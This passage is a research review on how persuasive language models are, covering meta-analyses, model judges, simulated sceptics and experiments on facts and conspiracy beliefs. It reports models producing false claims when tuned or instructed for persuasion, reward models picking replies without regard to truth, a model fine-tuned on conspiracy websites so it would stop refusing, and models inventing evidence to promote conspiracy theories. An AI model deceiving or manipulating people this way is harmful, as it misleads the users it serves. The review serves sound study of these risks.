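This result is compatible with the finding about disclosure. In the disclosure experiment, people had similar conversations but were told different things about the chatbot's purpose. In the field experiment, the open conversation was devoted to persuasion, while the covert chatbot had to wait for the user to bring up the topic. The open conversation also came last, so its effect had less time to fade. Covert arguments might work as well as open ones when people encounter them, and their overall effect might be small only because people seldom did.

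Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because people can refuse an openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot. This is a reason not to multiply the effects that Hackenburg and colleagues found by the number of people who use chatbots. The argument is weaker when people agree to such a conversation, for example because they want help deciding how to vote.

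### Averaging different outcomes

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 effects from seven studies that directly compared models with humans, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference, measured by a version of *d* corrected for small samples, was 0.02 in the models' favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

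Some of the studies measured more than one outcome. Hölbling and colleagues took one outcome from each experiment, whichever was closest to an actual change in belief or behaviour. They used perceived message effectiveness only when nothing closer was available. This rule is sensible, but the resulting data still combine different kinds of outcome.

| Outcome | Effects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude or agreement | 8 | Support for a policy |
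| Intention | 1 | Intention to act after reading a health message |
| Behaviour | 1 | Following a persuader's advice in a quiz |
| Perceived message effectiveness | 2 | Ratings of pro-vaccination messages |

The two ratings come from the study by Karinshak and others, and the published table lists them under "attitude". A reader who looked only at that column would think that 10 of the 12 effects were changes in attitude. Standardising the effects puts them on the same scale, but a difference of 0.2 in how people rate a message isn't equivalent to an equal difference in what they believe.

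The results also vary a lot around the average of almost zero. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about 76% of this variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. They don't give a prediction interval, but one can estimate it from the published figures. If the 12 effects had equal weight, the standard deviation of the true effects would be about 0.11, and the interval would run from roughly −0.2 to 0.3. A similar new study could therefore find a model clearly less persuasive or clearly more persuasive than its human competitors.

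Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain this variation by the model, the subject and whether the persuasion took place in a conversation. None of these made a significant difference when examined separately. When they combined all three, the models' persuasiveness relative to humans using the same format was 0.49 standard deviations lower in single messages than in conversations. But they estimated six numbers from 12 effects in this analysis, and they warn that it may have fitted chance patterns.

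The analysis covers models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all of which are now old. Its search for studies ended in May 2025, nearly five months before Hackenburg and colleagues began their experiments with debaters and canvassers.

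## Can software judge how persuasive an argument is?

Repeating the experiments with debaters and canvassers for every new model would mean recruiting thousands of people each time. Software could make such tests nearly free. Some programs learn to predict the scores that people give to arguments. More recently, researchers have prompted language models to judge an argument (a model judge), or to play an audience member and report whether that person's opinion has changed.

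### What a trained scorer reproduces

To train a scorer, researchers collect arguments that people have labelled, for example by rating them. The program adjusts itself until its output matches the labels, and the researchers then test it on new arguments. A perfect scorer would give each new argument the label those people would have given it, so what it measures depends on what the researchers asked them.

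Everyday arguments are rarely logically correct or complete, as Wachsmuth notes in *Assessment of the Quality of Argumentation*, so nearly all of them would fail a test of strict logic. In 2017 Wachsmuth and others proposed a broader taxonomy for software to use. They call an argument *cogent* if its premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion. It is *effective* if it persuades its audience, and *reasonable* if it helps settle the issue in a way the audience can accept, which includes answering the main objections.

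Cogency is close to what the earlier sections called argument quality. Experts read the arguments and scored them on all three dimensions, so the effectiveness scores are predictions of whether an argument would persuade people, not measurements of its actual effect. Political practitioners barely beat chance at that kind of forecast.

Other datasets rely on larger numbers of untrained raters. In *Which argument is more convincing?* (2016), Habernal and Gurevych had crowd workers choose the more convincing argument in about 16,000 pairs. Robinson and colleagues cite it as an example of measuring rhetorical appeal. IBM researchers later collected about 30,000 short arguments and asked raters whether they would recommend each one to a friend preparing a speech, regardless of their own opinion. That instruction may reduce raters' bias towards their own side, but it also makes them guess what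 would persuade someone else.

All these labels record perceived quality. A perfect scorer trained on such ratings would give letters A and B the same scores as the 300 readers did, 4.6 and 5.5. The health service would save the cost of the survey, but it would know no more about how many people each letter would persuade to register.

Individual labels are also noisy. Robinson and colleagues had seven people judge each pair of debate excerpts, and the judges' agreement was only 0.19 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Yet when they combined thousands of judgements into a ranking of debaters, left-leaning and centrist raters produced almost the same ranking, and so did men and women. Averages can therefore give scoring software a stable target, but that target is still what raters think of the text.

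### What votes in online debates record

Youk, Malik and colleagues (2024), in *Measures of Argument Strength*, used software to look for features associated with convincing arguments. They analysed 7,961 online debates and 42,716 judgements (about five per debate) of how well the two sides had argued. The software measured how often each side cited sources, how much it used specific quantities, how many different words it used and how abstract its language was.

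Readers were more likely to find a side convincing if it cited more sources, had a more varied vocabulary and wrote more abstractly, and less likely if it was more specific about quantities. The debaters chose their own words, so this doesn't show that numbers put readers off. For example, someone defending a tax may need figures while an opponent can appeal to freedom, and readers may have preferred the appeal to freedom for other reasons.

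The debates came from Debate.org, a website where users argued in writing and other users voted on who had done better. Luu, Tan and Smith (2019), in *Measuring Online Debaters' Persuasive Skill from Text over Time*, found that most voters there kept their original opinion and tended to vote for the side they already agreed with. This makes it harder to interpret another result from Youk and colleagues, who found that arguments seemed more convincing when they expressed moral values that mattered to the reader. A reader who shares a debater's values probably also shared the debater's opinion before the debate.

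Luu and colleagues tried to get around this by counting a vote for the more convincing debater only if the voter had disagreed with that debater beforehand. By this measure, winners wrote more, used more emotional words and asked fewer questions than losers. They did not include significantly more links to other websites, which the researchers used to measure how many sources a debater cited. Citations may impress readers more when they already agree with the debater, but the two studies also measured citation differently. These stricter votes are still ratings, since someone can admire an opponent's case without changing their own view.

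Some live debates poll the audience before and after, which is closer to measuring a change of attitude. *Winning on the Merits* (Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2017) found that the winning sides in such debates used stronger arguments. But nobody judged the strength of the arguments independently. A statistical model inferred it while learning to predict who won, so the finding is circular in much the same way as defining strong arguments by the thoughts they evoke.

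### Asking a language model for its verdict

A researcher can give a model judge two texts and ask which is more persuasive, without first training it on labelled arguments. Confidence in this method comes largely from tests on ordinary chatbot answers. In 2023, Zheng and others found that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences between two answers over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

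The same study found several biases. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, GPT-4 changed its verdict in about a third of cases. Some models also preferred answers padded with repetition. There were signs that models favoured their own text, but the data were too limited to establish this. Order bias is easy to address by running every comparison in both orders. A model's preference for its own text would be a more serious problem in tests of persuasion, because a developer may use one of its models to compare another with human writers.

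Length is harder to correct for, because it can affect how much a message persuades people. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its lead over them. A software judge's preference for length is therefore a bias only to the extent that people don't share it, and a judge that ignored length might underrate the messages that change the most minds.

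Chen, Chen and Li (2026) compared the two preferences in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* They took 3,016 pairs of replies from r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that OpenAI used. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta for changing the poster's view. They had eight language models play the poster, showed them one reply at a time and asked whether it had changed "their" view.

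The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Half the replies had earned a delta, so chance agreement was 0.5. GPT-5.5 did best. Its judgments matched those of the real posters 58.9% of the time, for a kappa of (0.589 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.18. GPT-4o-mini did worst, with a kappa of 0.08. Longer replies did better with both people and models, but length affected the models' judgments slightly less, so there was no sign here that the models overweighted it.

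Posters were more likely to award a delta to a reply whose vocabulary differed from their own, but the models judged such replies less likely to earn one. Replies that relied only on emotion had changed the poster's view in 42% of cases, while the models predicted 24% on average, though this gap is uncertain because there were only about 60 such replies. Bullet points and other formatting had almost the same estimated effect on people (an odds ratio of 1.06) as on the models (1.05), although Chen and colleagues describe the models as more responsive to them. The effect was statistically significant only for the models, whose estimate combined the judgements of all eight models.

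In *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection*, Hoang, Ransom and colleagues (2025) used the same forum but showed three older models both replies and asked which was more persuasive. They also had the models rate each reply on eight qualities, such as how interesting, truthful and shareable it was, then trained a classifier to predict from these ratings which reply had earned the delta.

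| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Tossing a coin | 50% |
| Eight models judging one reply at a time (Chen and colleagues) | 54–59% |
| Classifier using word counts (Hoang and colleagues) | 57% |
| Three models choosing between two replies (Hoang and colleagues) | 57–65% |
| Classifier using the models' ratings (Hoang and colleagues) | 73–83% |

Choosing between two replies is probably easier because a judge doesn't have to decide how good a reply must be to change someone's mind. The classifier's success suggests that the models' ratings contain useful information that isn't reflected in their overall verdicts. But the classifier was trained on thousands of deltas from this forum, and people who invite strangers to challenge their views may be persuaded by different things than people who receive a leaflet are.

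These are better tests than agreement with ratings. Both replies in a pair addressed the same person, so that person's readiness to change can't explain why only one succeeded. However, a delta is the poster's own report, and there is no comparison group. A good reply may also fail because an earlier one already made the same point. No judge could learn this from the text, so even a perfect judge of arguments would score below 100%.

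Using several models as judges may not help much because, as with human raters, averaging their judgments can't remove the errors they share. Chen and colleagues found that the models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people.

### A simulated sceptic, step by step

In *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, Roy (2025) had language models play both the persuader and the audience. Nine models took turns in each role, playing 18 invented people, among them a 52-year-old fisherman in Ghana and a 31-year-old Russian AI researcher in Germany. The topics came from about 1,500 tweets in a dataset on propaganda about the war in Ukraine. Each trial had five steps.

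1. The sceptic answers five questions about whether a tweet is true. Instead of recording one answer to each, the program reads the probability that the model assigns to every possible answer.
2. The program turns these probabilities into a score from 0 to 1 for each question. On a five-point scale, "strongly disagree" counts as 0, "disagree" as 0.25 and so on up to 1. If the model gives the five answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the score is 0.30.
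3. The persuader writes a paragraph in character, arguing for or against the tweet.
4. The sceptic answers the same five questions with the paragraph added to the prompt.
5. The program rescales each set of five scores to add up to 1, then calculates how far apart the two sets are.

The last step uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If *P* is the distribution before the argument, *Q* the distribution after it and *M* the average of the two, then

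JSD = ½ Σ *P* × ln(*P* / *M*) + ½ Σ *Q* × ln(*Q* / *M*)

A simpler invented case has one question with two answers. Before the argument, a sceptic gives "false" a probability of 0.8 and "true" 0.2. Afterwards the figures are 0.4 and 0.6, so the averages are 0.6 and 0.4. The two sums are

- before: 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.4) = 0.2301 − 0.1386 = 0.0915
- after: 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.6) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.4) = −0.1622 + 0.2433 = 0.0811

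Half of each gives a score of about 0.086. Identical distributions would score 0, and the maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69.

If the argument backfired and the probability of "true" fell from 0.6 to 0.2, *P* and *Q* would change places and the score would still be 0.086. A persuader that drove people away from its position would look as effective as one that won them over. Roy describes an earlier test, from a collection of language-model tests called BIG-bench, that added a plus or minus sign to show the direction of the change. Roy left out the sign because the thesis was mainly about the size of the change.

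Because the score ignores the direction of a change, small random shifts can't cancel out either. An irrelevant paragraph in the prompt would probably alter the sceptic's answers a little, and every such change would raise the average score. A control condition with irrelevant paragraphs would show how much of the score is unrelated to persuasion.

Roy's results depended far more on the sceptic than on the persuader. Average scores ranged from about 0.12 to 0.15 across the models that wrote the arguments, but from about 0.04 to 0.25 across the models that read them. For comparison, Roy's example of a sceptic whose stance flips, with stance scores going from 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, produces a divergence of 0.17, or 0.24 with logarithms to base 2. Surprisingly, the most persuadable model moved at least that far on average, on either scale, after reading one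 paragraph.

Roy argues that language models can stand in for people because they learned from text that people wrote, but treats checking this claim as outside the thesis's scope. The thesis does offer one indirect check. People tend to be persuaded more by those who resemble them, and scores were higher when the two characters had similar backgrounds, though only by about 1.6%.

### Persuading a model and persuading a person

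An earlier simulation by Breum and others, which Roy summarises, did include people. One model tried to persuade another, which played a sceptic about climate change, and human judges assessed the same kinds of argument. The judges valued factual knowledge more than the simulated sceptics did. A developer who used these sceptics to train a persuasive model might therefore teach it to leave out facts that would have impressed people.

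The instructions given to a simulated audience can also matter more than the message. Chen and colleagues reran their test, telling the models to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer instead of playing the poster. Based on the published error rates, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite judged about 80% of replies successful when it played the poster, but only about 20% as an observer. It was right a little over half the time in both roles. A report that a message "persuaded 80% of simulated readers" could therefore be a result of the prompt.

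Giving the models political identities creates another problem. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether six models endorsed real political messages. Assigning them partisan characters made their endorsements more polarised, especially for messages that used persuasion techniques. According to the study, endorsing a message is also not evidence of a changed attitude. A simulated conservative that endorses a conservative message may only be following its instructions.

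A simulated audience also changes from year to year. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, cite research in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade. If a developer replaced the model playing the sceptic with a newer one, every persuader's score could fall even if the messages stayed the same.

Sometimes, though, the model is the audience that matters. Suttle and Lillis study models as possible legal decision-makers, using 15 appeal cases on which real judges had disagreed. Other models write arguments of varying quality for the two sides, and the researchers measure how much the verdict depends on which models argued the case. A changed verdict is an actual effect here because the model's decision is the outcome of interest. The task also differs from scoring a debate, since the model has to decide the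 legal question, not who argued better.

### Predicting the results of real experiments

The best evidence for simulated audiences comes from comparing them with randomised experiments. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashwini Ashokkumar and others collected 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They used GPT-4 to simulate how a representative sample would respond in each condition, then compared the conditions as they would with real people.

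The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as the combined forecasts of a group of people. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation remained high for studies still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the accuracy didn't come only from results in that data. However, the predictions were consistently too large, so like surveys of intentions, they are better for choosing between messages than for estimating how many people each would persuade.

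Choosing between messages is also harder than this test. Across 70 experiments on different subjects, a model can do well by recognising which kinds of experiment produce large effects. A campaigner choosing between drafts with the same aim needs to know whether the drafts with higher scores have larger effects. The study's second archive is closer to that problem. It contains 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are very large experiments that test many interventions against the same outcome. The correlations were lower here, though comparable to those for combined expert forecasts. These megastudies covered social science generally, so they don't show how well a model would rank, say, 30 letters about organ donation.

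Smaller comparisons have had mixed results. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, gave models the same information that participants received in an experiment on how people judge the accuracy of information. The models reproduced the direction of several effects, but the size of the effects and the circumstances that changed them varied by model.

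Further training on human data can make a model's simulated answers more like people's. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, and the improvement extended to studies the models had not been trained on. But a simulation can match people's answers without matching the effect of a message. If 95% of both real and simulated Americans support organ donation, the simulation has the right average but could still be wrong about whether letter A or letter B wins more people over. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists how researchers have checked published simulations against human data. Some compared averages or the spread of answers, while others compared the effects of treatments such as message framing, which is the only one of these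 checks that tests whether a simulation can predict persuasion.

Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, consider simulated respondents too unreliable to replace people, and study ways to use them as a supplement. In a simple version, a model predicts the answers of everyone in a large sample, and the researchers survey a random subset to correct the predictions for the rest. For example, the model might predict that letter B will raise the average intention to register by 0.5 points more than letter A. If the predicted advantage in the surveyed group is 0.4 points larger than the real one, the researchers subtract 0.4 from 0.5 and get a corrected estimate of 0.1. This estimate is more precise than one from the surveyed people alone if the model predicts individual answers well. Poor predictions add little precision, but the correction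 still keeps their errors from biasing the result.

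## Do language models persuade by giving better arguments?

Language models change minds largely by making factual claims. When researchers stop models from using facts, most or all of the effect disappears. But people can rarely check a claim during a conversation, and false claims can work about as well as true ones. A model can therefore be very persuasive without giving good arguments.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive?

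Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The experiments therefore measured actual effects on people's opinions.

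The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the participant. The table shows how much each change added to the persuasive effect.

| Change | Added effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Picking replies with a reward model (open models) | 2.3 |
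| Picking replies with a reward model (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Training on earlier successful conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |

The researchers trained the reward model, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and showed the participant the one the reward model scored highest. This made a small open model, which can run on a laptop, about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, so the difference between them most likely comes from OpenAI's later training.

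Personal information increased persuasion much less than many people had feared, which fits the earlier finding that GPT-4's tailored messages were no more persuasive than its generic ones.

Each model also received one of eight instructions at random. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible, and the others added a strategy, such as telling stories. The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Two strategies did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing (appealing to the listener's own moral values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views before arguing).

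GPT-4o then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Instructions that produced more claims tended to produce larger effects. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but its interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99, so the strength of the relationship is very uncertain. Across all conditions in the study, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects.

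The researchers randomly assigned the instructions, but not the number of claims. A model told to supply facts may also write longer or more confident replies, and either could persuade people. The later experiments with debaters are ambiguous in the same way, because the limits that removed the AI's lead also reduced the number of claims it could make.

### The most persuasive models were less accurate

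A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from these conversations on a scale from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. Hackenburg and colleagues counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of the claims did.

Accuracy fell in several of the conditions that increased persuasion. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Its claims were also less accurate than those of the older, less persuasive version. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports election experiments in three countries. In all three, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than models arguing for their opponents.

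The researchers also used software to pick out the 500 conversations in the British study that should have been most persuasive, given the model, training and instructions. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. They contained 22.1 claims on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% overall. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 16 accurate and 7 inaccurate claims in the most persuasive conversations, against 5 accurate and 1 inaccurate in a typical one. Because the most persuasive conversations also contained about three times as many accurate claims, their errors alone don't show that the models persuaded people by misleading them.

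Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the errors themselves made models more persuasive. One model was no more persuasive when told to make up information than when told to use facts. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. They also found that conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. The errors may therefore be a by-product of producing many claims, because a model that has to keep adding claims may run out of accurate ones and start stating false ones.

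### Training on whatever changed minds

The reward model could also have encouraged errors, because its only target was how much people changed their minds. A false claim would score as highly as a true one that was equally persuasive. Using the reward model reduced the share of accurate claims in the open models by 2.2 percentage points. Training the same models on successful conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 points but made them no more persuasive.

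*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) did find a benefit from this kind of training. In the study, 835 Americans read short texts on ten political issues and gave their opinion before and after each one. Some read neutral texts, some read texts by GPT-4, and the rest read texts by a small open model at one of three stages of training.

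The researchers first trained the small model on conspiracy websites, because otherwise it sometimes refused to write persuasively. They then trained it on arguments from Anthropic's 2024 persuasion test. Finally, they used pairs of those arguments to teach it to prefer the one that had changed its reader's opinion more.

| Texts | Average change in opinion |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
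| Small model, after conspiracy websites | 0.103 |
| Small model, after Anthropic's arguments as well | 0.178 |
| Small model, after the pairs as well | 0.185 |

Adding Anthropic's arguments increased the effect by 0.30 standard deviations, but adding the pairs made no measurable difference. The last stage reused the same arguments, so there may have been little left to learn from them.

The gain is hard to interpret. Training on conspiracy websites may have made the model write poor arguments, and further training on ordinary arguments may have partly reversed that. Checking this would have required a model trained only on Anthropic's arguments, but that model would probably have kept refusing. GPT-4 also did no better than neutral text, which is odd because models of that generation changed opinions in several other experiments. Dalmiere and colleagues used a language model to check that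 their own model's writing was coherent, but they didn't report scores for accuracy or argument quality. Their results show that training changed the effect of the texts, but not whether it improved the reasoning.

### More claims are not the same as a better argument

A true claim may add nothing to an argument if it relies on evidence already given. The reader from the earlier example starts with odds of 0.25 that the comprehensive exam raises grades. By Bayes' rule, three separate studies, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, should raise those odds to 0.25 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2, or a probability of 0.67. If a chatbot instead makes three claims that all come from one such study, the odds should rise only to 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, or a probability of 0.33. Software that counts claims would record three in both cases.

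Fact-checking can catch false claims but not this kind of repetition. To judge whether an argument is cogent, critics would also have to check whether each claim is relevant to the issue, whether the claims together justify the conclusion, and whether the model left out an important objection.

With such scores, researchers could compare conversations that had the same number of claims but differed in quality. If the better arguments changed people's views more, the quality of the reasoning would explain part of the effect. If they didn't, people may have been impressed merely by the amount of information. The same doubt applies to human-written messages, which also tend to be more persuasive when they contain more evidence.

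According to the elaboration likelihood model, encouraging people to think about a language model's arguments should make them more persuasive if they are strong in that theory's sense. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) tried this by having people interact with a language model in ways meant to promote elaboration. These interactions were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Perhaps they didn't make people think much harder, or the arguments weren't good enough for more thought to help.

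### What model-written arguments look like

*Large language models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) compared the complexity and the moral and emotional language of arguments written by models and by people. The models used more complex grammar and more moral language, according to *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026).

Neither feature is a sign of good reasoning. A complicated sentence may contain a careful qualification, or it may hide a gap in the argument. These comparisons also don't show what persuades readers. Models may use a lot of moral language, but in the British experiments they were less persuasive when instructed to appeal to people's moral values.

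Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra studied what models do when nobody has asked them to persuade. They took questions from 40 Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge, and simulated 6,000 conversations with five models. For comparison, some conversations included an instruction to be persuasive. Software played both the user and the assistant, and another model labelled the persuasion techniques in each reply. Two human annotators had labelled a small sample, which helped the researchers choose and test the labelling model.

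Even when the models were not told to persuade, 7,654 of their 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasion technique. The most common was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies and 22.6% of popular human comments on the same posts. People relied more than the models did on negative emotions and the experiences of non-experts. In conversations about mental health, the models offered more encouragement than usual.

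When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, appeals to logic rose to 77.4%. Framing, or presenting information in a way that favours one side, also became much more common. Prompts for the user to reflect fell to 3.7%.

Poungpeth and colleagues acknowledge that finding a technique in a message doesn't mean the message persuades anyone. Their definition is so broad that it counts nearly every reply as persuasion. The label "appeal to logic" describes a style of writing, so it could apply to a fallacy as easily as to a sound argument. The audit is useful evidence that models tend to sound reasoned, but it doesn't measure whether they reason well or whether anyone changed their mind.

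### Taking the facts away

Some experiments have tested how much of a model's persuasive effect remains when it doesn't use facts. They build on *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), in which 2,190 people talked with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. The model responded with evidence tailored to each person. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. This was surprising because an influential view holds that such beliefs meet psychological needs and therefore resist evidence.

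To isolate the cause, the same researchers ran an experiment with 1,297 people and eight versions of the conversation, reported in *Just the facts*. The model still reduced belief when people knew it was meant to change their minds, when it kept its explanations short, and when it gave information without otherwise trying to persuade. It failed only in the version where it had to persuade people without any counterevidence.

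Participants who felt persuaded mostly credited the evidence, but people don't always know what changed their minds. The failure of the version without evidence is a more convincing sign that the evidence mattered, because we can compare how people's beliefs changed with and without it. The success of the concise version also suggests that a model doesn't need to overwhelm people with text to persuade them.

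Facts seem to matter somewhat less in elections. When Lin and colleagues stopped their chatbots from using facts and evidence, their persuasive effect fell by more than half, according to PsyPost. The effect that remained must have come from something else, perhaps appeals to values or a friendly conversation.

Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* quotes Costello as optimistic about people's willingness "to update their beliefs when shown good arguments". The experiments partly support this, since counterevidence was necessary for the effect on conspiracy beliefs. But the model was arguing against theories that are mostly false, so good evidence was easy to find. These results alone can't show whether people would have resisted bad evidence.

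### When there are few facts to use

A model has less evidence to offer in the days after a shocking event. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested models in this situation after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Within days of each event, they recruited people who suspected a conspiracy. Some discussed their theory with a model, some read a list of the known facts, and some talked to a model about an unrelated subject.

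After both events, the conversation about the theory reduced belief by about 7 points more on a 100-point scale than the unrelated conversation did. The list of facts reduced it by only about 1 point more than the unrelated conversation. The same kind of information may have helped more when the model could connect it to a person's own reasons, but people may also have skimmed the list.

Another model classified the sentences in these conversations, using a procedure that the researchers checked against human raters. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the chatbot relied less on facts and reasoning than in conversations about older conspiracy theories. It more often stressed how much was still unknown, asked people what evidence would change their minds and advised them to use credible sources.

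These can be good arguments even though they contain few facts, but some are easy to overstate. For example, a chatbot might argue that there is "no evidence" of a wider plot. As with the drug that fifty trials had found to be safe, a lack of evidence is informative only if people have looked hard enough to find some. Three days after a shooting, it is a good reason to suspend judgement and a much weaker reason to rule out a plot. A critic could make that distinction, whereas the experiment counted any fall in belief as a success.

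### The same argument from a different speaker

People may also trust a model because they see it as a neutral machine. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. The researchers also varied whether the model wrote in a human-like, conversational tone, which might build rapport. Neither change made a significant difference. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and belief in other poorly supported claims by about 5.

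*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found a different result with conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Belief fell by about 7 points when people thought they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they thought they were talking to a human. The model had the same instructions in both cases, so the quality of its arguments is unlikely to explain the gap. People rated the supposed human as more neutral, which may be why they were more willing to listen.

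The true gap may be smaller. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, whereas Boissin and others kept such people in their main analysis. The excluded people may have been harder to persuade in general. Their initial beliefs were similar to those of the other participants, which makes this less of a concern, but their scepticism could still have mattered. The studies also covered different topics at different times, and public opinion of chatbots may have worsened in between.

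Other evidence also suggests that the speaker matters. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that models persuade less when people see them as politically biased. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that researchers in these experiments may credit a model's arguments with effects that depend on what people believe about AI. In transcripts from the 2024 study, they found participants who dismissed the chatbot as naive, including one who told it that "the world is much darker".

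Such beliefs probably help explain why some people resist, but they don't explain the results of removing the facts well. The researchers assigned people to the different versions at random, so each group would have included similar numbers of admirers and sceptics. However, a chatbot without facts may seem less like an expert, and people may have been responding to that impression more than to the facts themselves.

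### Arguing for the conspiracy

The most direct way to separate good arguments from persuasive ones is to have a model argue for something false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), people named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. Software rated about nine in ten of the theories as false. The first three experiments used GPT-4o. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, and software with web access checked the model's claims.

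| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for: change in belief | Arguing against: change in belief | Arguing for: false claims | Arguing against: false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Told to use only accurate information | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, the model was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them. People also rated its arguments for the theories as stronger than its arguments against them (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5 in the first experiment). Ranking the arguments by perceived quality would therefore have put the less accurate side first. The arguments for the theories may have seemed stronger because more of their content was new to people.

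These experiments had no control group, but politeness should affect both sides about equally, and earlier studies found almost no change in people who talked about something else.

Instructing the model to be accurate more than halved the effect of its arguments for a conspiracy theory, without noticeably weakening its arguments against. This was partly because the model sometimes argued against the theory instead. But even when it did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% of the standard version's. This is some of the best evidence that the truth gives a persuader an advantage, provided the other side can't lie.

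A fourth experiment compared four newer models that were allowed to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and reduced belief in them. The other three increased belief, but those that lied most were not the most persuasive.

| Model, arguing for the theory | False claims | Increase in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | 20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | 16.1 |

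Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in many other ways. But the figures fit the British finding that false claims aren't especially persuasive in themselves. False claims are useful because a model can produce them for any conclusion, including one with little real evidence behind it.

The truth did have two other advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. In the fourth, participants also wrote a social media post about the theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. The proportion willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after participants heard the case against it, but rose by less than 9 points after they heard the case for it, whichever model they talked to. Software judged which side each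 post took. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe.

### Misleading people with true statements

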